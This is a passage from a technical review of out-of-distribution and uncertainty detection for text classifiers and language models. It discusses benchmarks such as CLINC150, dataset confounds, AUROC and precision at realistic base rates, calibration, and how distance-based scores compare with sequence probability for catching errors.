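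Some benchmarks hold out classes from a dataset, so the known and novel text come from the same source. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) reports experiments with 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents as the known classes. The difficulty of detecting the held-out text depends on which classes the researchers remove. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts from one broad area, such as computing, and used another, such as politics, as the novel text. Detection by distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of at least 95.3% on every such pair, but 80.1% when they held out 10 of 17 news topics in the HuffPost collection.

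*OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a tool for building text classifiers, uses four levels of novelty in its tests. "Close" inputs come from held-out classes in the same broad category as the familiar classes, and "mid" inputs come from held-out classes in other categories of the same dataset. The tests add "far" inputs from another dataset and "very far" ones made of random gibberish, in equal numbers.

### CLINC150

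Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, objected that held-out classes are a small, coherent set that differs a lot from the familiar data. Real users only partly know what a system can do, so they ask for all sorts of things. Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to imitate this. It has 22,500 requests for 150 supported intents and another 1,200 requests that match none of them. The supported intents cover ten domains, with 15 in each (*Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*, 2020).

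| Domain | Intent | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Transfer | move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking |
| Utility | Text | send a text to mom saying i'm on my way |
| Kitchen and dining | Food expiration | is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator |
| Out of scope | None | how are my sports teams doing |
| Out of scope | None | create a contact labeled mom |
| Out of scope | None | what's the extended zipcode for my address |

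Paid online workers wrote all the requests. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Some out-of-scope requests are mistakes, written for a supported intent but matching none. Others came from prompts based on topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four requests from any one prompt. Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. Larson and colleagues also converted everything to lower case, removed final punctuation, and put each worker's supported requests into a single split. The novel requests therefore resemble the familiar ones in style and length, which is rarely true of paired datasets.

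In one set of tests, BERT classified over 96% of supported requests correctly. Rejecting requests when its top probability was low caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Training BERT with an extra "out of scope" class caught 40.3% with 100 examples of that class and 59.2% with 250. Rasa, a chatbot platform, caught the most, 66.0% with 250 examples, but its accuracy on supported requests was about six points lower than BERT's.

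Even this dataset's difficulty depends on the reference set. Additional tests in the 2020 work on nearest neighbours used only one domain's 15 intents as the reference set and kept the same out-of-scope requests. A question about sports teams is closer to a system that tells jokes, sets alarms and suggests recipes than to one that only handles credit cards.

### What gives dataset pairs away

Text length alone distinguishes the two datasets in many of the standard pairs. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average length of 289 for newsgroup posts and 230 for IMDB reviews, but 48 for RTE's sentence pairs, 19 for SST-2, 13 for Multi30K and 10 for TREC-10. Arora and colleagues found that total log-likelihood fails on pairs that differ in length, as it did for Llama-2 on newsgroup posts. With IMDB as the reference set and SST-2 as the novel text,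 the AUROC was near 0, which means the score separated the two groups almost perfectly but rated the novel text as the more familiar.

Vocabulary also separates the datasets in each pair. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts from 80% of the test data to tell the reference set from the novel text, then scored it on the remaining 20%. Its AUROC was between 96.7% and 100% on twelve pairs of sentiment or sentence-pair datasets. Like Li and colleagues' oracle, it learned from novel examples, so it isn't directly comparable to the methods under test, but it shows that separating these pairs doesn't require understanding the text.

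Researchers sometimes choose test sets because of such differences. For example, *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (2022) checked that its novel test sets were different enough by comparing them with the training data on length, frequent words and the perplexity of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The perplexity was far higher on every novel set. This check is reasonable, but a very simple model can detect any test set that passes it easily.

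Baran and colleagues' results show how much detection difficulty varies among texts that researchers call novel. Their reference set was texts from seven HuffPost topics, averaging 10 words each. They compared eight detectors, all using the same fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the table gives the AUROC for two of them.

| Novel text | Average words | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
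| Ten other HuffPost topics | 10 | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Tweets on similar topics | 30 | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 10 | 84.2% | 96.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 133 | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Texts in other languages | 19 | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Familiar topics with words shuffled | 10 | 59.0% | 67.6% |

SST-2 was the hardest of the three review collections to detect. Baran and colleagues suspect that its texts are too short to contain much evidence. SST-2 is also the only one of the three whose texts are as short as the reference set's, so the detectors could not use length to tell the two sets apart. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

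The last row is the most worrying for users of these detectors. Baran and colleagues made nonsense texts by drawing random words from each familiar topic, keeping the original word counts. A person would reject these texts at once, but the best of the eight detectors barely did better than chance. Baran and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned network still behaves much like a model that counts words.

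More recently, *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) computed unfamiliarity scores with Qwen3-0.6B and compared novel and familiar texts only within the range of lengths both groups shared. The strong results from the unrestricted comparison disappeared, and a different set of scores looked useful. Restricting the lengths also changes which texts are in the sample, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

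Once a method's false positive rate reaches zero on an easy pair, that pair also can't show whether another method is better. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, reached zero on some of their nine dataset pairs with detectors trained on novel examples that a language model had written.

### New labels and new sources

Arora and colleagues tested whether confidence and likelihood detect different kinds of shift. Their argument starts from their split of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

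$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background term drops out of an ideal classifier's confidence because it is the same for every label, so confidence can't react to a change of style or source. The density $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$ reacts to changes in both the semantic features $\phi_s$ and the background features $\phi_b$, but a small change in meaning may be lost among many background features. This held in a simulation with 200 features, where the ideal classifier and the true density could be computed exactly. Confidence did better when the semantic features changed a lot, and it stayed at chance however far the background features moved.

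On real text, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the reference set and used its softmax confidence. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, which is about the same size, to predict the reference set's text and used its perplexity. Of the 14 pairs, two had a semantic shift, made by holding out classes, and 12 had mainly a background shift. The table shows the AUROC for a selection of pairs, with the word-count classifier for comparison.

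| Reference set | Novel text | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 classes of Wikipedia article | 10 other classes | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% | 99.6% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% | 99.8% |
| SNLI | Multi-NLI | Background | 96.7% | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| Multi-NLI | SNLI | Background | 75.7% | 56.1% | 99.7% |
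| Multi-NLI | RTE | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% | 96.7% |

Confidence did better than perplexity on both semantic pairs. Perplexity did better on all the background pairs except Multi-NLI against RTE, averaging 87.9% over the twelve, compared with 67.4% for confidence. The semantic result rests on only two pairs, both built by holding out topics. The news pair is the only one of the 14 on which the word-count classifier did worse than confidence, even though the classifier had seen examples of the novel topics.

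Both scores did poorly on sentence pairs that other researchers had altered to expose weaknesses in classifiers. With Multi-NLI as the reference set, perplexity had an AUROC of 4.5% and confidence had 55.3% on pairs in which one sentence repeats the other with a word replaced by its opposite. The perplexity result is another example of the problem with repetitive text.

### Rankings that change with the test set

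Baran and colleagues' results show the same dependence. The energy score beat softmax confidence on all six of their newsgroup pairs, by 1.2 to 5.1 points, and lost on all six pairs of review datasets, by at most 1.1 points. ViM, which combines hidden states with logits, beat nearest neighbours on every newsgroup pair, but each method won on three of the review pairs.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared four detectors on 16 pairs of image datasets, using the same network and training procedure throughout. No detector beat another on all 16. Mahalanobis distance came closest, beating softmax confidence on 14 pairs and ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence by Liang and colleagues, on 12. When they trained on only 10% of the familiar images, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on just 3 pairs and softmax confidence on 7. They attribute the drop to the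 covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

Their two artificial two-dimensional examples show why. In the first, the novel points are far from both the familiar points and the boundary between classes, so distance has an AUROC of 100% and softmax confidence has 0%. In the second, the novel points are close to the boundary and a few stray familiar points lie next to them, so softmax confidence has an AUROC of 100% and distance to the nearest training point has 32.5%. The classifier labels every familiar test point correctly in both examples, so its accuracy does not indicate which detector to choose.

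Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem to have one best method, and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which results are consistent. Averaging over more datasets does not settle which method is best, because the average still depends on the choice of datasets.

### What an AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system uses one. On CLINC150, softmax confidence from a fine-tuned BERT had an AUROC of 97.0% in the work on relative Mahalanobis distance, whereas Larson and colleagues' BERT caught barely half of the out-of-scope requests with a threshold on the same kind of score. The two groups trained their networks separately, which may explain part of the gap, and the choice of threshold probably explains much of the rest. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score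 over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. If that score was overall accuracy, the 100 out-of-scope validation requests made up only 3% of it, which favours a threshold that rejects few requests. With half the training data, the same procedure gave Rasa a threshold that caught 1% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 31.2% with all of it.

Developers need novel examples to measure how many novel inputs a threshold will catch. With only familiar inputs, they can choose what share of those to reject, say 5%, but can't tell how much novelty the threshold will detect. AUROC is a poor substitute for measuring detection at the chosen threshold. In Liu and colleagues' tests of frozen LLaMA 13B, cosine distance had a higher AUROC on travel requests than on banking requests (92.2% against 90.3%). But at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar requests, it accepted 73.0% of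 the novel travel requests and only 51.4% of the novel banking ones.

A detector's AUROC also depends on the mixture of novel inputs. For a fixed reference set, the AUROC on a mixture is the average of the AUROCs on its parts, weighted by their shares. Baran and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector scored 80.1% on other news topics and 99.8% on IMDB reviews. On a mixture of the two, its AUROC would be 82.1% if nine in ten novel inputs were news and 97.8% if nine in ten were film reviews. *OpenAutoNLU* uses equal shares of each kind of novel input, but a news site would probably see many new topics and hardly any gibberish.

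Benchmarks also contain far more novel inputs than most systems would meet. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which still uses CLINC150, describes a test split of 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones, so 18% are novel. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel and a detector flags a share $d$ of novel inputs and a share $f$ of familiar ones, the share of its flags that are correct, called precision, is

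$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 inputs were novel. The table compares that mixture with CLINC150's test split, for a detector that flags 90% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones.

| Inputs | Familiar | Novel | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 test split | 4,500 | 1,000 | 900 | 225 | 80% |
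| Traffic with 1% novel | 9,900 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in both rows. A stricter threshold would raise precision but catch fewer novel inputs. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of 98%, about as good as the best results on CLINC150. To make half of its flags correct when 1% of inputs are novel, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about 0.7% of familiar inputs, which would reduce detection of novel inputs from 90% to 68%.

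### What a test of calibration would need

Most of these benchmarks can't show whether a detector improves on calibrated confidence, because they don't record whether the answers to novel inputs were right. An out-of-scope request in CLINC150 has no right answer among the 150 intents, so a classifier that chooses one is always wrong. The same is true of held-out classes. These tests can show that confidence is too high on novel inputs as a group, but since every answer to a novel input is wrong, they can't show whether a score separates the novel inputs a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

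In pairs with a background shift, the test inputs have right answers because the training labels still apply. Arora and colleagues trained classifiers on one of five Multi-NLI genres, such as fiction or travel guides, and tested them on each of the others. Perplexity detected the change of genre with AUROCs from 60.6% to 92.7%. Accuracy never changed by more than 6.4 points and sometimes rose, so flagging a new genre would have caught few extra errors. Confidence detected the change at close to chance, with AUROCs from 45.3% to 59.2%, which is roughly what good calibration would produce in a classifier that still gets most answers right.

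A more useful test would take near-novel inputs with the same format and length as the familiar ones and grade the answers to both. Arora and colleagues' collection includes a possible starting point, a set of IMDB reviews that annotators edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. The edited reviews have known labels and are hard to recognise as novel: perplexity had an AUROC of 53.5%, confidence 63.7%, and even the word-count classifier only 77.5%. However, Arora and colleagues don't report accuracy on these reviews, which a test of calibration would need.

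Researchers could grade the answers that a model gave with about 90% confidence and compare accuracy between inputs the detector flagged and inputs it didn't. If 90% of the unflagged answers are right but only 60% of the flagged ones are, the unfamiliarity score contains information that the confidence lacks. If both groups are right 90% of the time, the score reflects a difference in source that doesn't affect the answers. With 100 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is 5 to 6 points, so a 30-point gap would be easy to detect but a 10-point gap would be only marginally detectable. Gathering 100 novel inputs from traffic in which 1% are novel would take about 10,000 logged messages, and more if the model answers only some of them with high confidence, so researchers would probably have to write the near-novel questions by hand, as Larson and colleagues did.

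## Whether unfamiliarity scores catch errors that confidence misses

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and reports 90% confidence every time. 900 of the questions resemble the reference set, and it gets 90% of them right. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and it gets 40% of them right. Overall it makes 150 errors, for an accuracy of 85%. Confidence can't pick out the errors, because it is the same for every answer.

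Adding a detector that flags 80% of the unfamiliar questions and 5% of the familiar ones, regardless of whether the answers are right, would flag 125 questions. About 52 of the flagged answers would be wrong, which is 35% of all the errors, and the other 73 (58%) would be right. Accuracy on the 875 accepted answers would rise to about 89%. Withholding the flagged answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

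The result depends on how well the chatbot handles unfamiliar questions. The table keeps the detector the same and changes only that accuracy.

| Accuracy on unfamiliar questions | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on accepted answers | Share of errors caught | Share of flagged answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 12.5% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 88.0% | 89.5% | 23.8% | 77.2% |
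| 40% | 85.0% | 88.9% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 88.2% | 42.5% | 38.8% |

In the top row, the detector does no better than withholding 125 answers at random, although its AUROC for novelty is the same as in the other rows. In the original case, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would catch only 60 of the 150 errors, because the other 90 are on familiar questions.

A real model's confidence varies from answer to answer and already catches some errors, so an unfamiliarity score is useful only if it helps catch errors that confidence misses. Testing this requires grading the model's answers.

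### Summaries and translations from new sources

In their 2022 work on selective generation, Ren and colleagues graded the outputs of two models. They fine-tuned the first, the summarisation model PEGASUS, on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. They then tested it on news from other publishers (near novelty) and on Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues (far novelty). They trained the second, an English-to-French translation model, on WMT15, a standard translation collection, and tested it on other kinds of text.

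They averaged the final-layer hidden states of the input tokens into one vector and those of the output tokens into another, then computed the relative Mahalanobis distance for each, with general web text as the background. As an alternative, they trained a logistic regression to tell familiar vectors from background ones. The table gives the AUROC for detecting novel text from the hidden states of the summaries.

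| Novel text | Perplexity of the summary | Relative distance | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Articles from 38 publications | 66.5% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Forum threads | 80.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Chat dialogues (SAMSum) | 85.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Perplexity tended to be lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC ones, which made them look more familiar. But even a score that detects new publishers may not detect bad summaries. This link was tested on 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources. Three paid raters scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the median was used as its score.

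Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well each score predicted the ratings. It is the share of pairs of summaries that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Perplexity had a $\tau$ of 0.256 on BBC articles, which means it put 63% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. On SAMSum dialogues, its $\tau$ fell to 0.068, or 53% of pairs. With 100 summaries per source, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

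### Combining distance with perplexity

Ren and colleagues combined the two signals in two simple ways. One, the rank sum, converts each score to a percentile among all the outputs and adds the two percentiles. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets 115, while one at the 60th and 40th gets 100. The system would therefore withhold the first summary, even though its wording is more predictable. The percentiles depend on which other examples are ranked, so a deployed system would need a fixed set to compare against.

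The other method is a linear regression trained on a random 10% of the data to predict automatic quality scores from perplexity and the input and output distances. For summaries, the score was ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The table gives $\tau$ with the human ratings, and both distances are relative.

| Source of the articles | Perplexity | Input distance | Output distance | Rank sum (perplexity and output distance) | Regression |
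|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (familiar) | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 | 0.350 | 0.402 |
| Reddit | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.214 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| SAMSum | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.385 | 0.415 | 0.422 |

Over all the data, adding distance raised $\tau$ from 0.300 to 0.422. On BBC articles, both combinations were slightly worse than perplexity alone. Unfamiliarity scores are evidently very little help in predicting which familiar articles the model will summarise badly.

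Input distance is the purest measure of novelty in the table because it doesn't depend on the summary. It had almost no relation to quality within any one source, yet it predicted quality better than perplexity did over the four sources together. Three quarters of the pairs in the combined set compare summaries from different sources, and average quality fell from 0.70 for BBC articles to 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for SAMSum (where 1 is the top rating). A score that only distinguished between sources could therefore do well. Such a score is still useful to a developer whose traffic mixes sources, but it can't show which of two Reddit stories has the worse summary.

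The output distance did carry some information within the novel sources. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the reference summaries. For a CNN and Daily Mail story about a driver who jumped into a creek to escape the police, the model wrote "All images are copyrighted". Raters gave this summary the lowest score, and it was among the three worst from that source by rank sum. A large output distance may reflect a bad answer directly, as well as an unfamiliar input.

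Better detection of novelty also didn't mean better detection of errors. Logistic regression on the output states matched or beat relative distance at recognising almost every novel source, but its $\tau$ with the ratings over all four sources was 0.213, compared with 0.385 for relative distance. Logistic regression gave similar scores to slightly and very novel sources, whereas relative distance placed news from other publishers between BBC articles and dialogues. The model summarised other publishers' news much better than dialogues, so measuring how novel a source was mattered more for detecting errors than cleanly separating familiar from novel sources.

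### Abstention curves and the legal texts

Ren and colleagues also plotted quality against abstention rate, because a correlation doesn't show what a user gains. At each rate, they removed that share of outputs, starting with the highest scores, and averaged the quality of the rest. At a rate of 25%, for example, a system with 400 summaries withholds the 100 it predicts to be worst. A score that predicts quality better leaves better outputs after removal, so its curve is higher.

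For summaries, the combined scores gave the highest average rating at almost every abstention rate. The rank sum mostly removed Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept the news articles until the abstention rate passed 30%. The area under the curve was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output distance, 0.478 for the rank sum and 0.481 for the regression. Output distance alone gave about 70% of the regression's improvement over perplexity.

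Translation is a better test of whether the scores are complementary. There, the input distance had a slightly smaller area than perplexity (0.623 compared with 0.627), but the sum of their ranks reached 0.647. That was marginally better than COMET (0.644), a separate network trained on human judgements of translations. Distance alone was better than perplexity only once the system withheld more than 65% of the translations.

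Most of this gain came from ranking sources against each other. The rank sum raised $\tau$ from 0.286 to 0.361 over all the translations, but lowered it from 0.222 to 0.161 within the Koran texts and from 0.225 to 0.154 within the information technology texts.

The next table shows how easily each source could be identified from its input distance and how well the model translated it. Translation quality is the average BLEURT score, a learned measure in which higher is better.

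| Text | AUROC of input distance | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 38.9% | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 79.8% | 0.731 |
| Held-out familiar text | n/a | 0.674 |
| Medicine | 84.0% | 0.643 |
| Information technology | 95.9% | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 94.3% | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 96.9% | 0.552 |
| Koran | 95.7% | 0.491 |

The method succeeded at detecting new sources, except for the legal texts. None of the scores, including perplexity and COMET, distinguished these from familiar text, and the highest AUROC was 51%. Shared vocabulary may explain this. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training sample, compared with 45.4% for the held-out familiar text.

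Accepting the legal texts counts as a failure of novelty detection, but it was the right decision because the model translated them better than any other kind of text. The distance did separate the 2014 news from familiar text, with an AUROC of about 80%, but the model translated the news better than the familiar text. A strict threshold on distance would have withheld many good translations.

### Tests on large language models

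These models were small and specialised. The translation model learned only from its training collection, and the summariser's fine-tuning data was a natural reference set. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work on decoder-only models like those behind chatbots, but did not test this. Tests of larger models soon gave worse results.

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), an open-source toolkit for measuring uncertainty in generated text, included scores of this kind in its first benchmark. It measured them with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which compares a score's abstention curve with those of random and ideal rejection:

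$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose two of four answers are right. An ideal score rejects both wrong answers first, so the accuracy of the remaining answers goes from 50% to 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 79%. Random rejection averages 50%. A score that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gives 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 67%. Its PRR is its gain over random rejection divided by the ideal score's gain, or $0.167/0.292 = 0.57$. A score that rejects both right answers first has a PRR of −1.

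When Llama-2 7B translated German into English, the probability of the whole output had a PRR of 0.44, and Mahalanobis distance had a PRR of −0.07. A hybrid of the two kinds of score, built with the ranking method described earlier for text classification, reached only 0.21. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the PRR was 0.44 for output probability, −0.02 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.30 for the hybrid.

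*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) later used stricter measures of quality and newer models. The table gives the PRR for Mistral 7B.

| Questions | Sequence probability | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, conversational | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
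| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.47 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.47 |
| GSM8k, arithmetic word problems | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On three of the four datasets, distance was no better than random rejection. Sequence probability, which needs no reference set, did far better. The hybrid mostly matched sequence probability, so adding distance usually didn't help. The one clear exception was GSM8k with Stable LM 2, a 12-billion-parameter model, where the hybrid scored 0.50, compared with 0.35 for sequence probability and 0.29 for distance.

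For outputs of 25 to 85 characters, pooled over both models and all the tasks, the hybrid did much worse than sequence probability alone, with a PRR of 0.02 compared with 0.57. Li and colleagues also found that hybrids of distance and confidence gave no consistent gain on images.

The tests behind these results differ in an important way from those on summaries and translations, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 training examples from each dataset for methods that need a reference set, then ranked the answers to that dataset's own test questions. Nearly all of those questions are familiar relative to the reference set, so a novelty score has little to detect, just as the distances had almost no relation to quality on BBC summaries.

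The benchmark therefore shows that distance doesn't find errors on familiar inputs, but it doesn't test whether distance would help if a chatbot's traffic mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. That would require combining several datasets, drawing the reference set from only one of them, and ranking all the answers together.

The GSM8k result remains unexplained, though answer length may be the reason. GSM8k's reference solutions average 129 tokens, while those of the other three datasets have three or four. The score uses the hidden states of the generated text, and a long incorrect solution contains more text that could look unusual than a one-word answer does.

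### Distances to correct answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to make distance scores work for large language models by changing both the hidden states and the reference set. They measured the distance of each token in an answer from the tokens of answers that graders marked as good, then trained a regression on the results from every layer. Averaging the distances instead of the hidden states keeps evidence that is lost when opposite token vectors cancel out, as in the earlier example from Hofmann and colleagues.

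Tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B confirmed that distances from a single vector per answer perform close to random on most datasets, whichever layer supplies the vector. Token distances did better on every dataset except SAMSum, where all the versions performed similarly. Middle layers usually gave the best results. Restricting the reference set to good answers raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

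The method computes the means and covariances from one part of the graded answers and trains the regression on the other, so that the regression doesn't learn from answers already in the reference set. It compresses the layers' distances to ten numbers before the regression, since neighbouring layers give similar values. The table shows the PRR on Llama 3.1 8B, using relative distances.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Regression on distances | Regression with sequence probability added | Hybrid |
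|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |

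The new scores are much better than sequence probability on arithmetic, exam questions and medical questions, but little or no better on short factual questions. They are worse on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where the perplexity of the summary is the best method tested, at 0.242. On MMLU, distance and probability each have a PRR of 0.4 to 0.5 alone and 0.816 combined, so they evidently carry different information.

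The method increases answer time by 5% to 8%, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers. On most datasets, 200 to 500 graded examples gave results only slightly worse than thousands did. Vazhentsev and colleagues lacked the resources to test models with more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether these gains persist in the much larger models now in use.

They also tested each method on datasets it had not seen, after training it on 400 examples from each of the other datasets. This is the closest they come to addressing unfamiliar inputs.

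| Dataset left out of training | Sequence probability | Regression with sequence probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum summaries | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

The regression with sequence probability scored lower than sequence probability alone on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, so training on other datasets hurt its performance there. The hybrid did better, but it barely differed from sequence probability on three of the five datasets and gained mainly on MMLU. Oddly, it scored higher on MMLU than when its training data included MMLU (0.609), which suggests that the result depends on details of the tuning.

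### Novelty detection or supervised error prediction

The method uses the mathematics of novelty detection but doesn't measure novelty in the earlier sense. Its reference set contains the answers the model got right, so a question familiar in wording, topic and source can still get a high score if its answer's hidden states resemble those of few correct answers. This helps it catch errors on familiar questions, which input novelty can't do. In the example of 1,000 questions, the detector misses about 97 errors, 85 of them on familiar questions.

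The regression makes the method less like novelty detection and more like error prediction with distances as inputs. In a novelty detector, a larger distance always means a less familiar input. The regression fits the sign and size of each layer's weight to graded answers, so if large distances in some layer went with right answers, it would learn to treat them as evidence of a right answer. Unlabelled familiar text alone is not enough to learn this. Vazhentsev and colleagues call the method supervised and compare it with other supervised error predictors, including SAPLMA, a small classifier that reads a hidden state and predicts whether a statement is true.

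The same is partly true of the regression on summaries, which learned from outputs with quality scores. The rank sum uses no quality scores and assumes only that greater distance means worse output. Its $\tau$ of 0.415 was close to the regression's 0.422, and this result is the best evidence in these studies that novelty itself helps to find errors. But the evidence comes from small models, 400 rated summaries and sources on which quality happened to fall with distance.

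Supervised error predictors can also fail on inputs unlike their training examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, SAPLMA's PRR fell from 0.481 to −0.097 on MMLU and from 0.388 to 0.091 on SciQ when it was trained on other datasets instead. A developer who relies on an error predictor might want a separate novelty score to flag unfamiliar inputs, but none of these studies tested this combination.

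### Better ranking and better calibration

The gains so far are all in ranking, because $\tau$, AUROC, PRR and abstention curves measure only whether worse answers come first. Users also need to know how often an answer with a given score is right. They can't read this directly from a rank sum of 115 or a squared distance of 900, because neither is a probability.

The 1,000 questions show how better calibration differs from better ranking. If the system keeps reporting 90% for everything, its Brier score is 0.130. Lowering every confidence to 85% makes it perfectly calibrated overall, but the Brier score falls only to 0.1275. Reporting 58% for flagged answers and 89% for the rest is also perfectly calibrated, and it lowers the Brier score to 0.117. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rises from 50% to 63%. Here the detector improves the ranking, and the calibration comes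 from grading some answers and reporting each group's observed accuracy.

Vashurin and colleagues similarly separate ranking from calibration. They convert an uncertainty score to a confidence by estimating the average quality of answers with similar scores in a held-out calibration set. One version sorts the scores into bins, and another, called isotonic, fits a curve that never rises as uncertainty rises. The isotonic version leaves the ranking unchanged, so the PRR stays about the same, but its confidence is much closer to the measured quality than when scores are simply rescaled to between 0 and 1. Such a conversion can also make a useless score look well calibrated. If the score ranks answers at random, the curve is nearly flat, and almost every answer gets the average quality as its confidence.

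The conversion was fitted on examples from the same datasets as the test, so the result doesn't show whether calibration holds on new kinds of input. In the example, suppose the developer calibrates when 10% of questions are unfamiliar, and the share later rises to 30%. The detector and the chatbot haven't changed, but only 46% of flagged answers are now right instead of 58%, and 86% of unflagged ones instead of 89%. Flagged answers are still much less likely to be right than unflagged ones, but both confidence figures are too high. Recalibration that uses distance has the same problem.

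Neither Ren and colleagues nor Vazhentsev and colleagues report calibration. Their regressions predict a quality score for every output, so checking it would take little extra work. Someone could group the outputs by predicted quality, split each group into familiar and unfamiliar sources, and compare the average prediction with the average grade in each part. A regression could rank outputs well across all the sources and still overestimate the quality of Reddit stories and underestimate that of BBC articles.

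## What unfamiliar means for a general-purpose language model

The tests on summaries, translations and graded answers each had a clear reference set. A general-purpose chatbot has none, and even its training text, the most obvious candidate, is a poor choice. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that training corpora are often proprietary and that computing statistics over a whole corpus would take too much computation even for someone who had access to it. A sample small enough to handle could easily be biased.

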